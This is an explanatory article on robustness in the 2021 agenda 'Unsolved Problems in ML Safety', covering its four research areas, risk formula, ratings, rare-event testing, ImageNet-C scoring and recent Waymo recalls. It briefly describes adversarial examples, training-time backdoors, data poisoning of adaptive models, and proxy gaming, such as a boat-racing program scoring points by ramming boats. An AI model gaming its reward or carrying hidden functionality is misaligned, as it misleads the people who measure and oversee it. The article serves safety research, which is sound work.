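# Robustness in the 2021 agenda "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety"

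## The 2021 paper and its four areas of safety research

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) is a position paper on the safety of machine learning (ML), the branch of artificial intelligence in which computers learn tasks from examples. Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI posted it online on 28 September 2021. They sort safety research into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. The first, robustness, concerns a system's ability to keep working under unusual, extreme or hostile conditions.

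For each problem, the authors explain why it matters and suggest projects, mostly ones that researchers could begin or continue within a few years. The paper reports no experiments. The authors expected most readers to be technical ML researchers, and they describe their list as incomplete. Two years later, Hendrycks (2023) summarized the paper under the same title for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. By then he had completed a doctorate at Berkeley, with Steinhardt as one of his advisers, and become director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

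Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) define ML Safety as research "aimed at making the adoption of ML more beneficial", with an emphasis on long-term risks and on the "long tail", the many kinds of event that are each rare but together matter a great deal. Alone, this definition would include much ordinary engineering, since a more accurate product is usually more beneficial. They narrow it by concentrating on cases where they expect greater capability to make systems less safe, and on safety problems that look likely to get harder during the 2020s.

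### How a model learns, and two ways it can fail

Most of the paper concerns neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. To build one that turns speech into text, engineers collect many recordings with correct transcripts. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs a recording through the network, measures how far the output is from the transcript, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The engineers then test the network on recordings they held back, and the share it transcribes correctly is its test accuracy. Nobody writes rules for what a word sounds like, and engineers cannot simply read such rules off the weights afterwards.

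A good test score predicts future performance only while future data resembles the test data. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give the example of a speech system trained only on clean recordings. It performs very poorly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its wrong answers, a problem some of the researchers had seen in their own systems. The misplaced confidence can do as much harm as the error, because a medical classifier that is wrong but confident gives nobody a reason to send the case to a doctor. Amodei and colleagues therefore want a model to often perform well on unfamiliar data, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help.

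If the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to any given input stays the same, engineers can partly correct for the change by weighting each training example x by p\*(x)/p₀(x). Here p₀(x) is how common x is in the training data, and p\*(x) is how common it is in use. Suppose that a tenth of the training recordings are noisy, while half of those in use will be. Each noisy recording then counts 0.5/0.1, or five times, and each clean one 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56 times. If the training set has no noisy recordings, the denominator is zero and weighting cannot help. If it has only a few, their large weights can let them dominate the result and make it unreliable. Amodei and colleagues add that engineers cannot test whether the right answers stay the same, since they have few or no correct answers for the data in use.

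An adversarial example is an input deliberately built to make a model err. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, but an attacker with a copy of the network can hold the weights fixed and adjust the input to increase the error. With a photograph, the attacker changes many pixels by tiny amounts, each in the direction that pushes the network toward a wrong label. The picture looks the same to a person, but the network mislabels it, often with high confidence. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), a short preview of the paper, uses such an image to show that small, carefully chosen changes are enough to break an ML system.

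### The case for starting early

Hendrycks and colleagues observe that for many years the field had focused on making ML systems work. They give three reasons for doing safety research before the systems become more powerful.

Early design choices can be hard to change later. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" cites a 1984 report by Frola and Miller for the US Department of Defense, which found that roughly 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. The paper also cites the Internet, which began as an academic tool with no provision for security and still needs patching decades later. Safety methods also need time to reveal their own faults. For example, Alfred Kempe's proof that four colors are enough for any map passed peer review and stood for years before another mathematician found the flaw. The 75% figure calls for some caution because it describes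 aircraft, and developers replace ML models far more often than air forces replace airplanes. A poor choice inside one model may not last long, so the comparison fits better for things that carry over between models, such as training methods and the software around them.

The second reason is that methods for making ordinary software safe do not carry over to machine learning. Ordinary software consists of explicit instructions in separate modules, so an engineer can often trace a fault to a few lines and correct them. A neural network's behavior comes from weights that nobody can interpret directly. Its errors are hard to localize, no short patch removes them all, and it may develop abilities its designers did not plan. Engineers test it on specific cases, which reveals little about other cases. Hendrycks and colleagues note that safety methods for electromechanical hardware failed to cover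 the new problems that software brought, and they expect software methods to fall short for ML in the same way. This reason is the most specific to machine learning, and distribution shift supports it directly. For example, a speech system can pass every test its makers devised and still fail in a noisy room.

The third reason is competition. Firms gain by keeping costs low and releasing products early. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" uses Boeing as its example. To keep pace with its competitors, Boeing built the 737 MAX with unsafe design choices and pressured inspectors, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. Regulators tend to act only after a catastrophe, and even then lobbying or the fear of falling behind other countries can hold them back. One company's failure doesn't show how often competition has this effect, but it does show that it can happen in a closely regulated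 industry, which supports the paper's argument against leaving safety to markets and regulators alone. The paper argues that a larger research community would ease the pressure. If safe methods already exist and cost little, firms have less reason to cut corners, and regulators can set higher and more specific standards.

### Four areas, twelve problems

The authors state a short aim for each area, and an appendix lists twelve problems under them.

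| Area | Aim | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Create models that withstand adversaries, unusual situations and Black Swans (events outside past experience that have extreme effects) | Black Swans and tail risks; adversarial robustness |
| Monitoring | Detect malicious use, keep watch on predictions and find unexpected functions in models | Anomaly detection; representative outputs; hidden model functionality |
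| Alignment | Build models that represent human values that are hard to specify, and that optimize them safely | Value learning; translating values to action; proxy gaming; value clarification; unintended consequences |
| Systemic safety | Use ML to address risks in how people and institutions handle ML systems, such as cyberattacks | ML for cybersecurity; informed decision making |

The two robustness problems correspond to the two failures above. Black Swan robustness is about the most extreme distribution shifts, where almost nobody has met the new situation before. Adversarial robustness is about attackers, including those who change an input enough for a person to see the difference.

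Monitoring serves the people who operate a model. An anomaly detector warns them of unusual inputs or behavior, but if it raises too many false alarms, they will stop paying attention. Representative outputs give an accurate impression of the model. They should be calibrated, so that when a model gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time, and honest about what the model has and has not learned. Hidden functionality includes backdoors, which an attacker plants during training. For example, a building's face recognition system might work normally but admit an intruder who wears a particular piece of jewelry. Hidden functionality also includes abilities that surprise the developers, such as the arithmetic that larger versions of the language model GPT-3 could do without being explicitly taught.

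Alignment is the largest group. Value learning means finding better approximations of things like wellbeing and fairness, which are much harder to measure than clicks or viewing time. A system that represents a value accurately may still fail to act on it, and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* treats this as a separate problem. Proxy gaming is scoring well on a stand-in measure without achieving what the measure stands for. In one boat racing game, a program earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. Value clarification is closer to philosophy. People's values change, and the paper calls for systems that can help find mistakes in the goals people set. Unintended consequences are outcomes that neither the person who set the goal nor the system pursuing it aimed for. The paper's example is a platform that maximizes clicks to approximate enjoyment and ends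 up with addicted users.

Systemic safety research uses machine learning to reduce risks from the surroundings of ML systems. Researchers could build tools that detect intruders or repair insecure code, since an attacker who controls a computer can control the model that runs on it. They could also build forecasting and advisory tools for political leaders and military command centers. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" calls this second approach speculative but supports it with the example of the Cold War, when misunderstandings between governments brought the world close to catastrophe several times even though nuclear weapons were reliable.

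Hendrycks and colleagues argue that work on one area cannot replace work on the others. A model with good objectives could still misgeneralize in a Black Swan event and pursue the wrong goal, or an attacker could compromise the software it runs on. They compare the areas to slices of Swiss cheese, a familiar image in accident prevention. Each layer has holes, but several layers together stop more hazards than any one alone. The appendix lists the problems, rates the importance, neglectedness and tractability of each, and relates the areas to a formula for risk.

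The 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, who included Schulman and Steinhardt, set out five problems about accidents: side effects, reward hacking, oversight on a limited budget, safe exploration and distribution shift. Reward hacking was an early name for much of what Hendrycks and colleagues later called proxy gaming. Their 2021 paper extended the 2016 paper's work on robustness and on parts of alignment, added problems that had come with very large models, such as unexpected abilities, and widened the scope to the setting in which people use ML systems.

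### Revisions and a change of name

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* went through four revisions, on 30 October and 25 December 2021 and on 29 April and 16 June 2022. The 2021 versions called the fourth area "External Safety", and the abstract described it as reducing hazards in deployment. By spring 2022 it was called "Systemic Safety". The description of alignment also changed. In October 2021 Hendrycks was still describing it as "steering ML systems", while the abstract in the paper's online record has "reducing inherent model hazards".

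The 2021 abstract described every area except alignment by what researchers would do about hazards. The later abstract describes all four that way: withstanding hazards, identifying them, reducing those inherent in models, and reducing those in the wider system. The 2021 word for alignment, "steering", suggests an operator controlling the model, while the replacement locates the danger in the model itself.

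"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" applies the change inconsistently. Its fifth section is headed "Systemic Safety", but the abstract and two of the three appendix tables use "External Safety" for the same area, which contains the same two problems under either name. The abstract also keeps the older phrase for alignment. Hendrycks used "Systemic Safety" in his 2023 summary, where he mistakenly gave the paper's title as "Concrete Problems in ML Safety", mixing it with the title of its 2016 predecessor. Robustness kept its description, "withstanding hazards", and its place at the top of the list through the revisions.

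## Why robustness may have been placed first

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* gives no reason for the order of its four areas, so any explanation of why robustness comes first is an inference. The most natural one is that Hendrycks and his co-authors thought robustness mattered most. This can be tested against the paper's appendix, which contains a formula for risk, tables of the risks and hazards that each problem addresses, and ratings.

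### The risk formula

In the appendix, a hazard is anything that could cause harm, and risk is the product of how common the hazard is, how much contact people or systems have with it, and how much harm the contact does. Hendrycks later shortened the formula in "Open Problems in AI X-Risk" (2022), a post he published with a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

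risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" illustrates hazard, exposure and vulnerability with a wet floor. A fan that dries the floor sooner reduces the hazard, and the paper compares this to systemic safety because the fan changes the surroundings. Heeding a warning sign reduces exposure, as monitoring does. Young adults are less vulnerable than elderly people if they slip, and robustness likewise makes an ML system less vulnerable. The paper gives no wet-floor example for alignment, adding only that it makes systems inherently less hazardous. A fair counterpart would be a floor that stays rough when wet.

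To see how the formula behaves, suppose an office has 50 wet patches a year, 20 people walk across each one, and one crossing in 100 ends in an injury.

| Change | Wet patches | Crossings per patch | Chance of injury | Injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Fans halve the patches | 25 | 20 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Signs halve the crossings | 50 | 10 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Better shoes halve the chance of injury | 50 | 20 | 0.005 | 5 |
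| All three | 25 | 10 | 0.005 | 1.25 |

Halving any one factor halves the risk, so the formula gives no reason to put vulnerability, and with it robustness, ahead of the other factors. Ranking them would require other information, such as which factor is easiest to reduce.

The comparison is a little complicated because the four areas share three factors. Alignment and systemic safety both act on the hazard, alignment on the part from the model and systemic safety on the part from its surroundings. If leaking pipes caused 30 of the 50 wet patches and rain on visitors' coats caused the other 20, halving only the leak patches would leave 35 patches and 7 injuries. The size of each part would differ between ML systems, so this doesn't produce a general ranking either.

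Another limit of the formula is that, taken literally, it implies perfect robustness would be enough, because reducing any factor to zero removes the risk. The vulnerable party in the wet-floor example is a person, while in robustness research it is the ML system. In the 2022 post, Hendrycks and his co-author define robustness as reducing vulnerability to hazards from outside the model. If a model has a harmful goal, the model itself is a hazard to people, and making it withstand storms and attackers does not protect them from it. It might even help the model pursue the goal more reliably.

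### Which risks and hazards each area addresses

The appendix also sorts risks by who or what they threaten. The authors took the scheme from a framework of the US Department of Defense and replaced its category for personnel with one for ML systems. Risks to an ML system concern whether a single model works reliably in the near term. Operational risks concern whether an organization can run it safely. Institutional and societal risks concern whether the institutions that affect ML systems act efficiently and prudently. Future risks cover all of these over a longer period. For each of the twelve problems, the authors mark the risks that progress would directly reduce. Counting their marks by area gives this picture:

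| Area | ML system risks | Operational risks | Institutional and societal risks | Future risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 2 of 2 problems | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Monitoring | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Alignment | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Systemic safety | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Robustness would not come first if the areas were ordered by how many kinds of risk they reduce. Work on either of its problems does not directly reduce institutional and societal risks, while work on alignment and systemic safety addresses all four kinds. But the authors treat these ratings as a description of the present. They expect organizations and institutions to depend more on ML over time, and a model that copes with Black Swans would then protect them too.

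Another possible reason for the order is that the areas run outward from the individual model to the world around it. Going down the list, the counts show a falling share of problems that protect a single system and a rising share that protect institutions and society. This would explain why robustness and monitoring come before alignment and systemic safety, but not why robustness comes before monitoring, because the two have the same shares in both columns.

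The authors then list five types of hazard. "Known unknowns" have been identified but are only partly understood, and "unknown unknowns" have not been identified by anyone. Emergent hazards appear only when a system grows or its parts combine. Long-tail hazards are unusual or extreme events, and the fifth type is adversaries and deception. The types overlap, and one event can be a different type for different people. Their example is the stock market crash of 1987, which was a known unknown to a few observers and an unknown unknown to nearly everyone else.

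According to the appendix, research on Black Swans helps with every type of hazard except adversaries, while research on adversarial robustness helps with adversaries and known unknowns. Anomaly detection, a monitoring problem, is the only one of the twelve problems that helps with all five types. But the problems in each of the four areas together cover all five types, so no area covers more types of hazard than another.

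### The ratings

The clearest evidence on priority is a set of ratings. The authors give each problem one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability, to show where an additional researcher could have the most impact. They explain that an important problem may be a poor choice if it is so popular that researchers get in each other's way, or if nobody can make progress on it yet. The dots have these meanings:

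| Dots | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Progress reduces the risk of catastrophes | One of the ten most researched topics at leading conferences | A large effort would probably achieve little for now, because key ideas are missing or the work needs far more capable models |
| 2 | Progress directly reduces risks from potential permanent catastrophes | Some attention at leading ML conferences, or closely related problems that get plenty | Researchers can expect steady progress |
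| 3 | Progress directly reduces risks from more plausible permanent catastrophes | Few related papers appear regularly at leading ML conferences | A large effort would achieve a lot, and easy gains remain |

More dots always mean a stronger case for working on the problem, so a single dot for neglectedness means that the field is crowded. The ratings are as follows:

| Area | Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
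|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Black Swans and tail risks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Monitoring | Representative outputs | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Hidden model functionality | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Value learning | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Translating values to action | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Alignment | Proxy gaming | 3 | 2 | 2 |
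| Alignment | Value clarification | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Alignment | Unintended consequences | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Systemic safety | ML for cybersecurity | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Systemic safety | Informed decision making | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Placing robustness first was not a claim that it had the highest priority. Neither robustness problem is among the five with the top rating for importance, and adversarial robustness is the only problem with one dot for neglectedness. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" does not combine the three columns, but adding up the dots gives adversarial robustness the lowest total of the twelve problems, at 5. Anomaly detection and ML for cybersecurity share the highest, at 8. Multiplying the dots instead puts the same problems at the top and bottom.

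"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" calls its ratings a rough sketch and adds some qualifications that favor robustness. A crowded problem can have neglected parts, and the paper describes defense against unforeseen types of attack as fairly neglected. Newcomers may also do better on popular problems with well-defined tasks than on neglected ones where nobody knows how to begin. If every researcher followed the ratings, the neglected problems would soon be crowded. The appendix ends by saying that safety research will have to adapt whichever problems turn out to be "the most or least essential", and that its success depends on a large and capable research community.

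### The Swiss cheese figure

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" makes a case for working on all four areas that does not depend on ranking them. It illustrates the case with a row of Swiss cheese slices, one for each area. If each slice stopped nine hazards in ten and the holes were in unrelated places, one hazard in 10,000 would get through all four. Removing any one slice would raise that to one in 1,000.

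Real layers are unlikely to fail independently. An attacker's trick that fools a model might also fool a second model that monitors it. If every trick that beats one also beats the other, the two slices protect no better than one. The authors call the figure highly simplified, and it is better evidence of how they thought about safety than of how much protection four layers would give. The figure fits the formula if no area is ever perfect, because each factor then stays above zero and reducing any of them is still worthwhile.

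In the version of the figure that Hendrycks reprinted in his doctoral dissertation, robustness is the third label, after systemic safety and monitoring and before alignment. The accompanying argument begins with alignment, then turns to Black Swans, attackers, insecure software and the need for human monitoring. If Hendrycks and his coauthors had held a firm view about which area came first, they would probably have kept to one order.

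### A familiar problem for the intended readers

A more likely explanation is that robustness was the area the paper's readers knew best. The introduction gives it as an example of a long-standing challenge that now needs new approaches. The neglectedness rating puts adversarial robustness among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. According to the 2022 post, one paper on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000 citations by then, while the most cited paper on anomaly detection had a little over 1,000.

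In the same post, Hendrycks and his co-author write that the 2021 paper was for an academic audience, much of which "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". They don't mention the order of the areas, but the remark shows that the 2021 authors had considered what their readers would accept. The paper's layout is consistent with this. Its opening pages are about aircraft, the Internet and economic competition, while permanent catastrophes come up in the appendix, in the scale for importance. A researcher who doubted the value of safety work would have found a section on stop signs and fooled malware detectors an easy place to begin.

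The post also lists "safety community building" among the benefits of work on adversarial robustness. Many ML researchers already study the topic, so it can introduce them to safety research without requiring them to change fields.

In his 2023 summary, also titled *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks wrote that he and his co-authors hoped to highlight safety problems that may be under-emphasized. This is some evidence against the idea that they put robustness first because it was the most heavily researched area, unless they expected a familiar opening to make readers more receptive to the rest. The summary keeps the original order and, like the paper, gives no reason for it.

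The post covers many of the same problems for readers who were already concerned about existential risk, and its order is alignment, robustness, monitoring and systemic safety. That order fits the idea that robustness came first in the paper to suit academic readers, but it is weak evidence because the audience was not the only difference. The post was also meant to explain how each problem bears on existential risk, and three of its four alignment problems were new or substantially recast: models that avoid gaining unnecessary power, models that state only what they hold to be true, and models that make moral decisions.

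The post also raises adversarial robustness from two dots to three for importance, on the ground that safe superintelligence would need high reliability. It leaves neglectedness at one dot and tractability at two. If the dots mean the same as in the paper, a change of purpose was enough to give robustness the top rating for importance in the same year that it lost first place in the list. Hendrycks evidently did not order the list by importance. He and his co-author decline to argue that any one area matters more than all the others, because they want researchers to spread their efforts.

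Rare events no longer have a separate entry. The introduction to the robustness section still mentions unforeseen and highly consequential events, and it cites Tesla's attempt to make its cars more reliable with petabytes of driving data, which had not solved the problem. The entry on anomaly detection covers spotting rare events. The post does not explain the omission. It limits the list to problems that researchers could study without also speeding up AI progress in general, but it does not state that work on rare events failed this condition.

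### The 2016 agenda and the authors' own research

Continuity with the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues is a weaker explanation. It helps explain why the 2021 agenda includes robustness but does little to explain why robustness comes first, since the 2016 paper put distribution shift last of its five problems. Alignment, which partly continues the 2016 agenda, also comes third in the 2021 one, after monitoring, which includes problems that "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" describes as new.

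The authors' expertise is a better-supported explanation, since people often begin with what they know best. The robustness section cites earlier work by all four authors. Hendrycks had tested image classifiers on distorted pictures, Carlini had broken published defenses against adversarial examples, Steinhardt had worked on defenses with mathematical guarantees, and Schulman had studied how well agents trained by trial and error cope with unfamiliar situations. But Hendrycks had also helped revive research on anomaly detection, and Carlini had studied backdoors, so expertise would explain an opening section on monitoring almost as well.

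Hendrycks's dissertation, *Machine Learning Safety* (2022), shows how large a part this research played in his career. It collects his papers under two headings, reliability and then alignment. Reliability combines robustness, which he describes as withstanding change, with anomaly detection, which he describes as detecting it. The reliability chapter contains seven papers and runs to about 90 pages, while the alignment chapter contains two papers and runs to fewer than 30. Steinhardt chaired the dissertation committee. Another member, Thomas Dietterich, had worked with Hendrycks to build one of the main robustness tests, which applies 75 common distortions, such as blur, noise and bad weather, to a standard set of test photographs.

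The dissertation gives no reason for its order either. The simplest explanation is chronological. Hendrycks began working on anomaly detection in 2016, while the alignment papers he reprints date from around 2021. His introduction also connects the two headings to the risk formula, which gives them equal weight. Reliability reduces vulnerability and exposure, and alignment reduces the hazards that come from powerful systems themselves.

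The fourth chapter reprints a shortened version of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. It still opens with four areas, robustness first, but it omits the section on monitoring and puts the material on systemic safety under the heading for alignment. In the conclusion, Hendrycks credits the paper with introducing the idea of systemic safety and with having "disentangled" alignment from other goals such as robustness and monitoring. He does not mention the order of the areas.

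### The order of explanation

Robustness may also have been placed first because the later sections rely on the earlier ones. The robustness section introduces adversarial examples, and the monitoring section explains backdoors by contrast with them. The discussion of proxy gaming in the alignment section refers back to the sections on adversarial robustness, anomaly detection, and honest outputs. The robustness section contains no references to later sections. A reader who starts at the beginning therefore meets most of the ideas before needing them.

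This explanation requires no guess about what the authors thought of their readers, and it accounts for the placement of both robustness and monitoring. It is compatible with the explanation from familiarity, since a well-known problem is also a convenient basis for explaining less familiar ones. But the dependence between sections could just as easily be a result of their order, because once robustness came first, for whatever reason, later sections would naturally have referred back to it.

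The 2022 post also stops treating proxy gaming as clearly a separate area. It describes proxy gaming as a combination of adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and the search for unexpected abilities, and moves it to a list of possible additions at the end. Proxy gaming had relied most on the earlier sections, so without it the post could open with alignment and lose little clarity.

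## Rare and extreme events

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* uses a stock market crash and the stop sign as examples to introduce its first robustness problem, Black Swans and tail risks.

In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading programs overreacted to unusual movements in the US stock market. Their selling pushed prices down, which led to more selling, and within minutes shares had lost a trillion dollars in value. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" uses the crash to show that computer systems can cause rare events as well as fail in them. Testing a single trading program on past prices would not have revealed the danger, because past prices do not react to the program's trades.

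Even a stop sign can be hard for a driverless car, which has to recognize the sign and work out whether it applies. The sign may be tilted, partly hidden or made of electric lights. A driver should ignore a stop sign on a shirt, on an open gate, on the raised arm of a toll booth, or held upside down by a traffic officer. One on the side of a school bus applies only when the bus has stopped and swung the sign out. In his 2021 preview, Hendrycks listed other road scenes that could confuse a model, such as an ambulance in front of a green light, the reflection of a pedestrian, and a person half hidden by a board on their back.

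### Why ordinary tests miss rare events

If a situation occurs once in 100,000 cases, there is about a 61% chance (0.99999^50,000) that a test of 50,000 random cases will not include it. Engineers would then learn nothing from the test about how a system handles that situation.

The long tail contains many such situations. Imagine 1,000 kinds of odd event, each occurring once in 100,000 cases. Together they make up 1% of everything the system meets, so they matter, but a random test covers them slowly:

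| Random test cases | Chance of missing any one kind | Kinds missed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 61% | 607 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 368 |
| 300,000 | 5% | 50 |
| 500,000 | 0.7% | 7 |

Even when a test includes a rare case, failing it barely changes the average score. One failure in 50,000 cases lowers measured accuracy by 0.002 percentage points. A single case also can't show whether the system fails in that situation every time or one time in ten.

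No sample of past cases, however large, contains an event that has never happened, so "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" treats longer testing alone as not enough to address Black Swans.

### The limits of more data and of human performance

In training, too, as a developer collects more data, most of the new examples resemble ones the model already handles. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* noted that petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of driving data had not closed the gap on rare events, a point the 2022 post repeats, and that Internet data had not closed it either. The paper predicted that environments more complex than roads would be harder still.

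For the kinds of event in the table, a tenfold increase in data reduces the number missed from 607 to 7. But events that occur once in ten million cases would need a hundred times as much data for the same coverage, and parts of the world change while the developer is collecting it. The argument against relying on data alone is strongest for these rarer and newer events.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also argues that matching human robustness would not be enough. It cites the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19, which whole societies struggled to handle. A system that only matched people would presumably struggle too. This argument applies better to systems that help run markets or public health than to cars, for which a careful human driver is a reasonable standard. However, cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day, which human drivers are less likely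 to do.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" gives two further reasons to expect rare and extreme events to become a bigger problem. Future systems will work in larger and more closely connected environments, where feedback loops can make events more extreme. Companies also have good reason to make products reliable in situations customers often meet, but little reason to prepare for events outside anyone's experience. The paper concludes that systems in settings dominated by rare events need to be "unusually robust".

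### The proposed research

The first proposal is to build benchmarks that stress-test systems until they break, using events that include ones people find difficult. Testers can stage a rare situation 1,000 times instead of waiting for it to occur, which avoids the sampling problem. But to estimate how often a system will fail in real use, they also need to know how common the situation is, and they often have to guess. For example, if a car fails 200 of 1,000 staged cases and the situation occurs once in 100,000 real cases, the car will fail in that situation about twice per million real cases.

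"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" suggests simulating some rare events with artificial data that reproduces the structure of real ones, as car companies already do with simulated roads. Simulation is cheap and safe, but it covers only the events that its designers thought of and modeled well.

Benchmarks should also focus on "wild" distribution shifts, which cause large drops in accuracy, rather than "mild" ones. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on ordinary data, 93% on mildly shifted data and 55% on wildly shifted data. A new method could recover only two points on the mild test but 40 on the wild one, so the wild test shows much more clearly whether the method works.

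A fixed set of test questions can't reproduce something like the Flash Crash, so "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" proposes interactive environments in which a system's outputs change what happens next. One example would be a simulated market where a trading program's own orders move the price. The paper also calls for environments with sudden shocks that permanently alter the rest of the run, such as the collapse of a bridge on a delivery robot's usual route. Such environments could also reveal agents that competently carry out the wrong task, such as an assistant that books a flight to the wrong city.

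Developers could then use these tests to improve their systems. One method is data augmentation, or altering existing training examples to make new ones. A developer might add artificial fog to a street photograph or blend several distortions, producing images that would be difficult or impossible to collect. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also encourages researchers to look for unusual but helpful sources of data, since a system trained on many strange situations is likely to handle new ones better.

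The last proposal is that models should be able to keep learning after release, since training can't anticipate everything. This creates a new weakness, because anyone who can supply the new data can try to corrupt what the model learns. For example, if a spam filter keeps learning from messages that users mark as legitimate, a spammer with many accounts could mark his own messages that way until the filter lets them through. Faster learning would help the filter adjust to real changes, but it would also let the spammer succeed sooner. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" therefore calls for research on defending adaptive systems against poisoned data, meaning data planted to make a model learn the wrong thing.

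### How ImageNet-C scores robustness

ImageNet-C is an early example of a stress test. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It applies 75 distortions to photographs from ImageNet, which image classifiers sort into 1,000 categories. There are 15 types of distortion, called corruptions, each at five levels of severity. Some are digital faults, such as the blocky marks left by JPEG compression.

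The researcher must first train a network without any of these corruptions, because a network can learn to handle a specific distortion without becoming more robust in general. Earlier studies had found that training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types. People, by contrast, cope easily with photo filters they have never seen.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so raw error rates are not comparable. Fog, for instance, usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. For each corruption, the corruption error (CE) is

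CE = (sum of the model's error rates at the five severities) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities)

This example uses only two severities for simplicity. If a model misclassifies 60% of images at one severity and 40% at the other, and AlexNet misclassifies 80% at both, the model's error relative to AlexNet's, called the corruption error, is (60 + 40) ÷ (80 + 80), or 62.5%. The mean corruption error is the average of the corruption errors for all 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

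A network can get a good score because it classifies all images better, including clean ones. A second measure, relative corruption error, first subtracts each network's error on clean images from its error on corrupted ones. If the model in the example is wrong on 25% of clean images and AlexNet on 45%, the model's score is (35 + 15) ÷ (35 + 35), or about 71%. The model still loses less accuracy to the corruption than AlexNet, but its advantage is smaller than under the first measure, where it scored 62.5%.

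The 2019 results show why this distinction matters:

| Network | Error on clean images | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 |

ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images but only 23% fewer on corrupted ones. SqueezeNet was slightly better than AlexNet on clean images but worse on corrupted ones. On the relative measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that robustness had barely changed between AlexNet and the ResNet networks, despite several years of progress in accuracy on clean images. ResNet-50 also handled some corruptions much better than others, with an error score of 57 on brightness and 89 on frosted-glass blur.

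These scores are out of date, because networks trained since then on far larger image collections make many fewer errors on ImageNet-C. The benchmark measures average performance over a known list of distortions, so it tests for common problems more than for Black Swans. A later variant, ImageNet-C-Bar, uses different distortions to check whether methods that do well on the original list also work on new ones.

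Other benchmarks use differences that arise naturally. WILDS, a collection of datasets released in 2020, includes tissue images from hospitals that supplied no training data and wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. ImageNet-R, from the same year, contains paintings, cartoons and sculptures of ImageNet objects. Natural differences are closer to what a system encounters in use, while artificial ones let researchers control the severity and repeat the test exactly. Neither kind can replace the other, because a method can do well on one and poorly on the other.

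### Driverless cars in 2025 and 2026

Driverless cars are the paper's main example of the long tail, and they now carry passengers in large numbers. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates in 15 US cities. Its recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 include these five:

| Recall | Vehicles | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving on before a stopped school bus had turned off its signals | Software update |
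| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not always stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads | Limits on where and when the cars drive, while Waymo worked on a final fix |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | Software update and operational changes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, while Waymo works on a final fix |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | Software update |

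US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. On 17 October 2025, after media reports that Waymo cars had failed to do so, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo explained the cause in its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

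The feature and the duty to stop both already existed. The fault appeared when a change elsewhere in the software brought them into conflict, so testing each one separately could have missed it. More driving data might not have prevented it either, since the previous software had not behaved this way.

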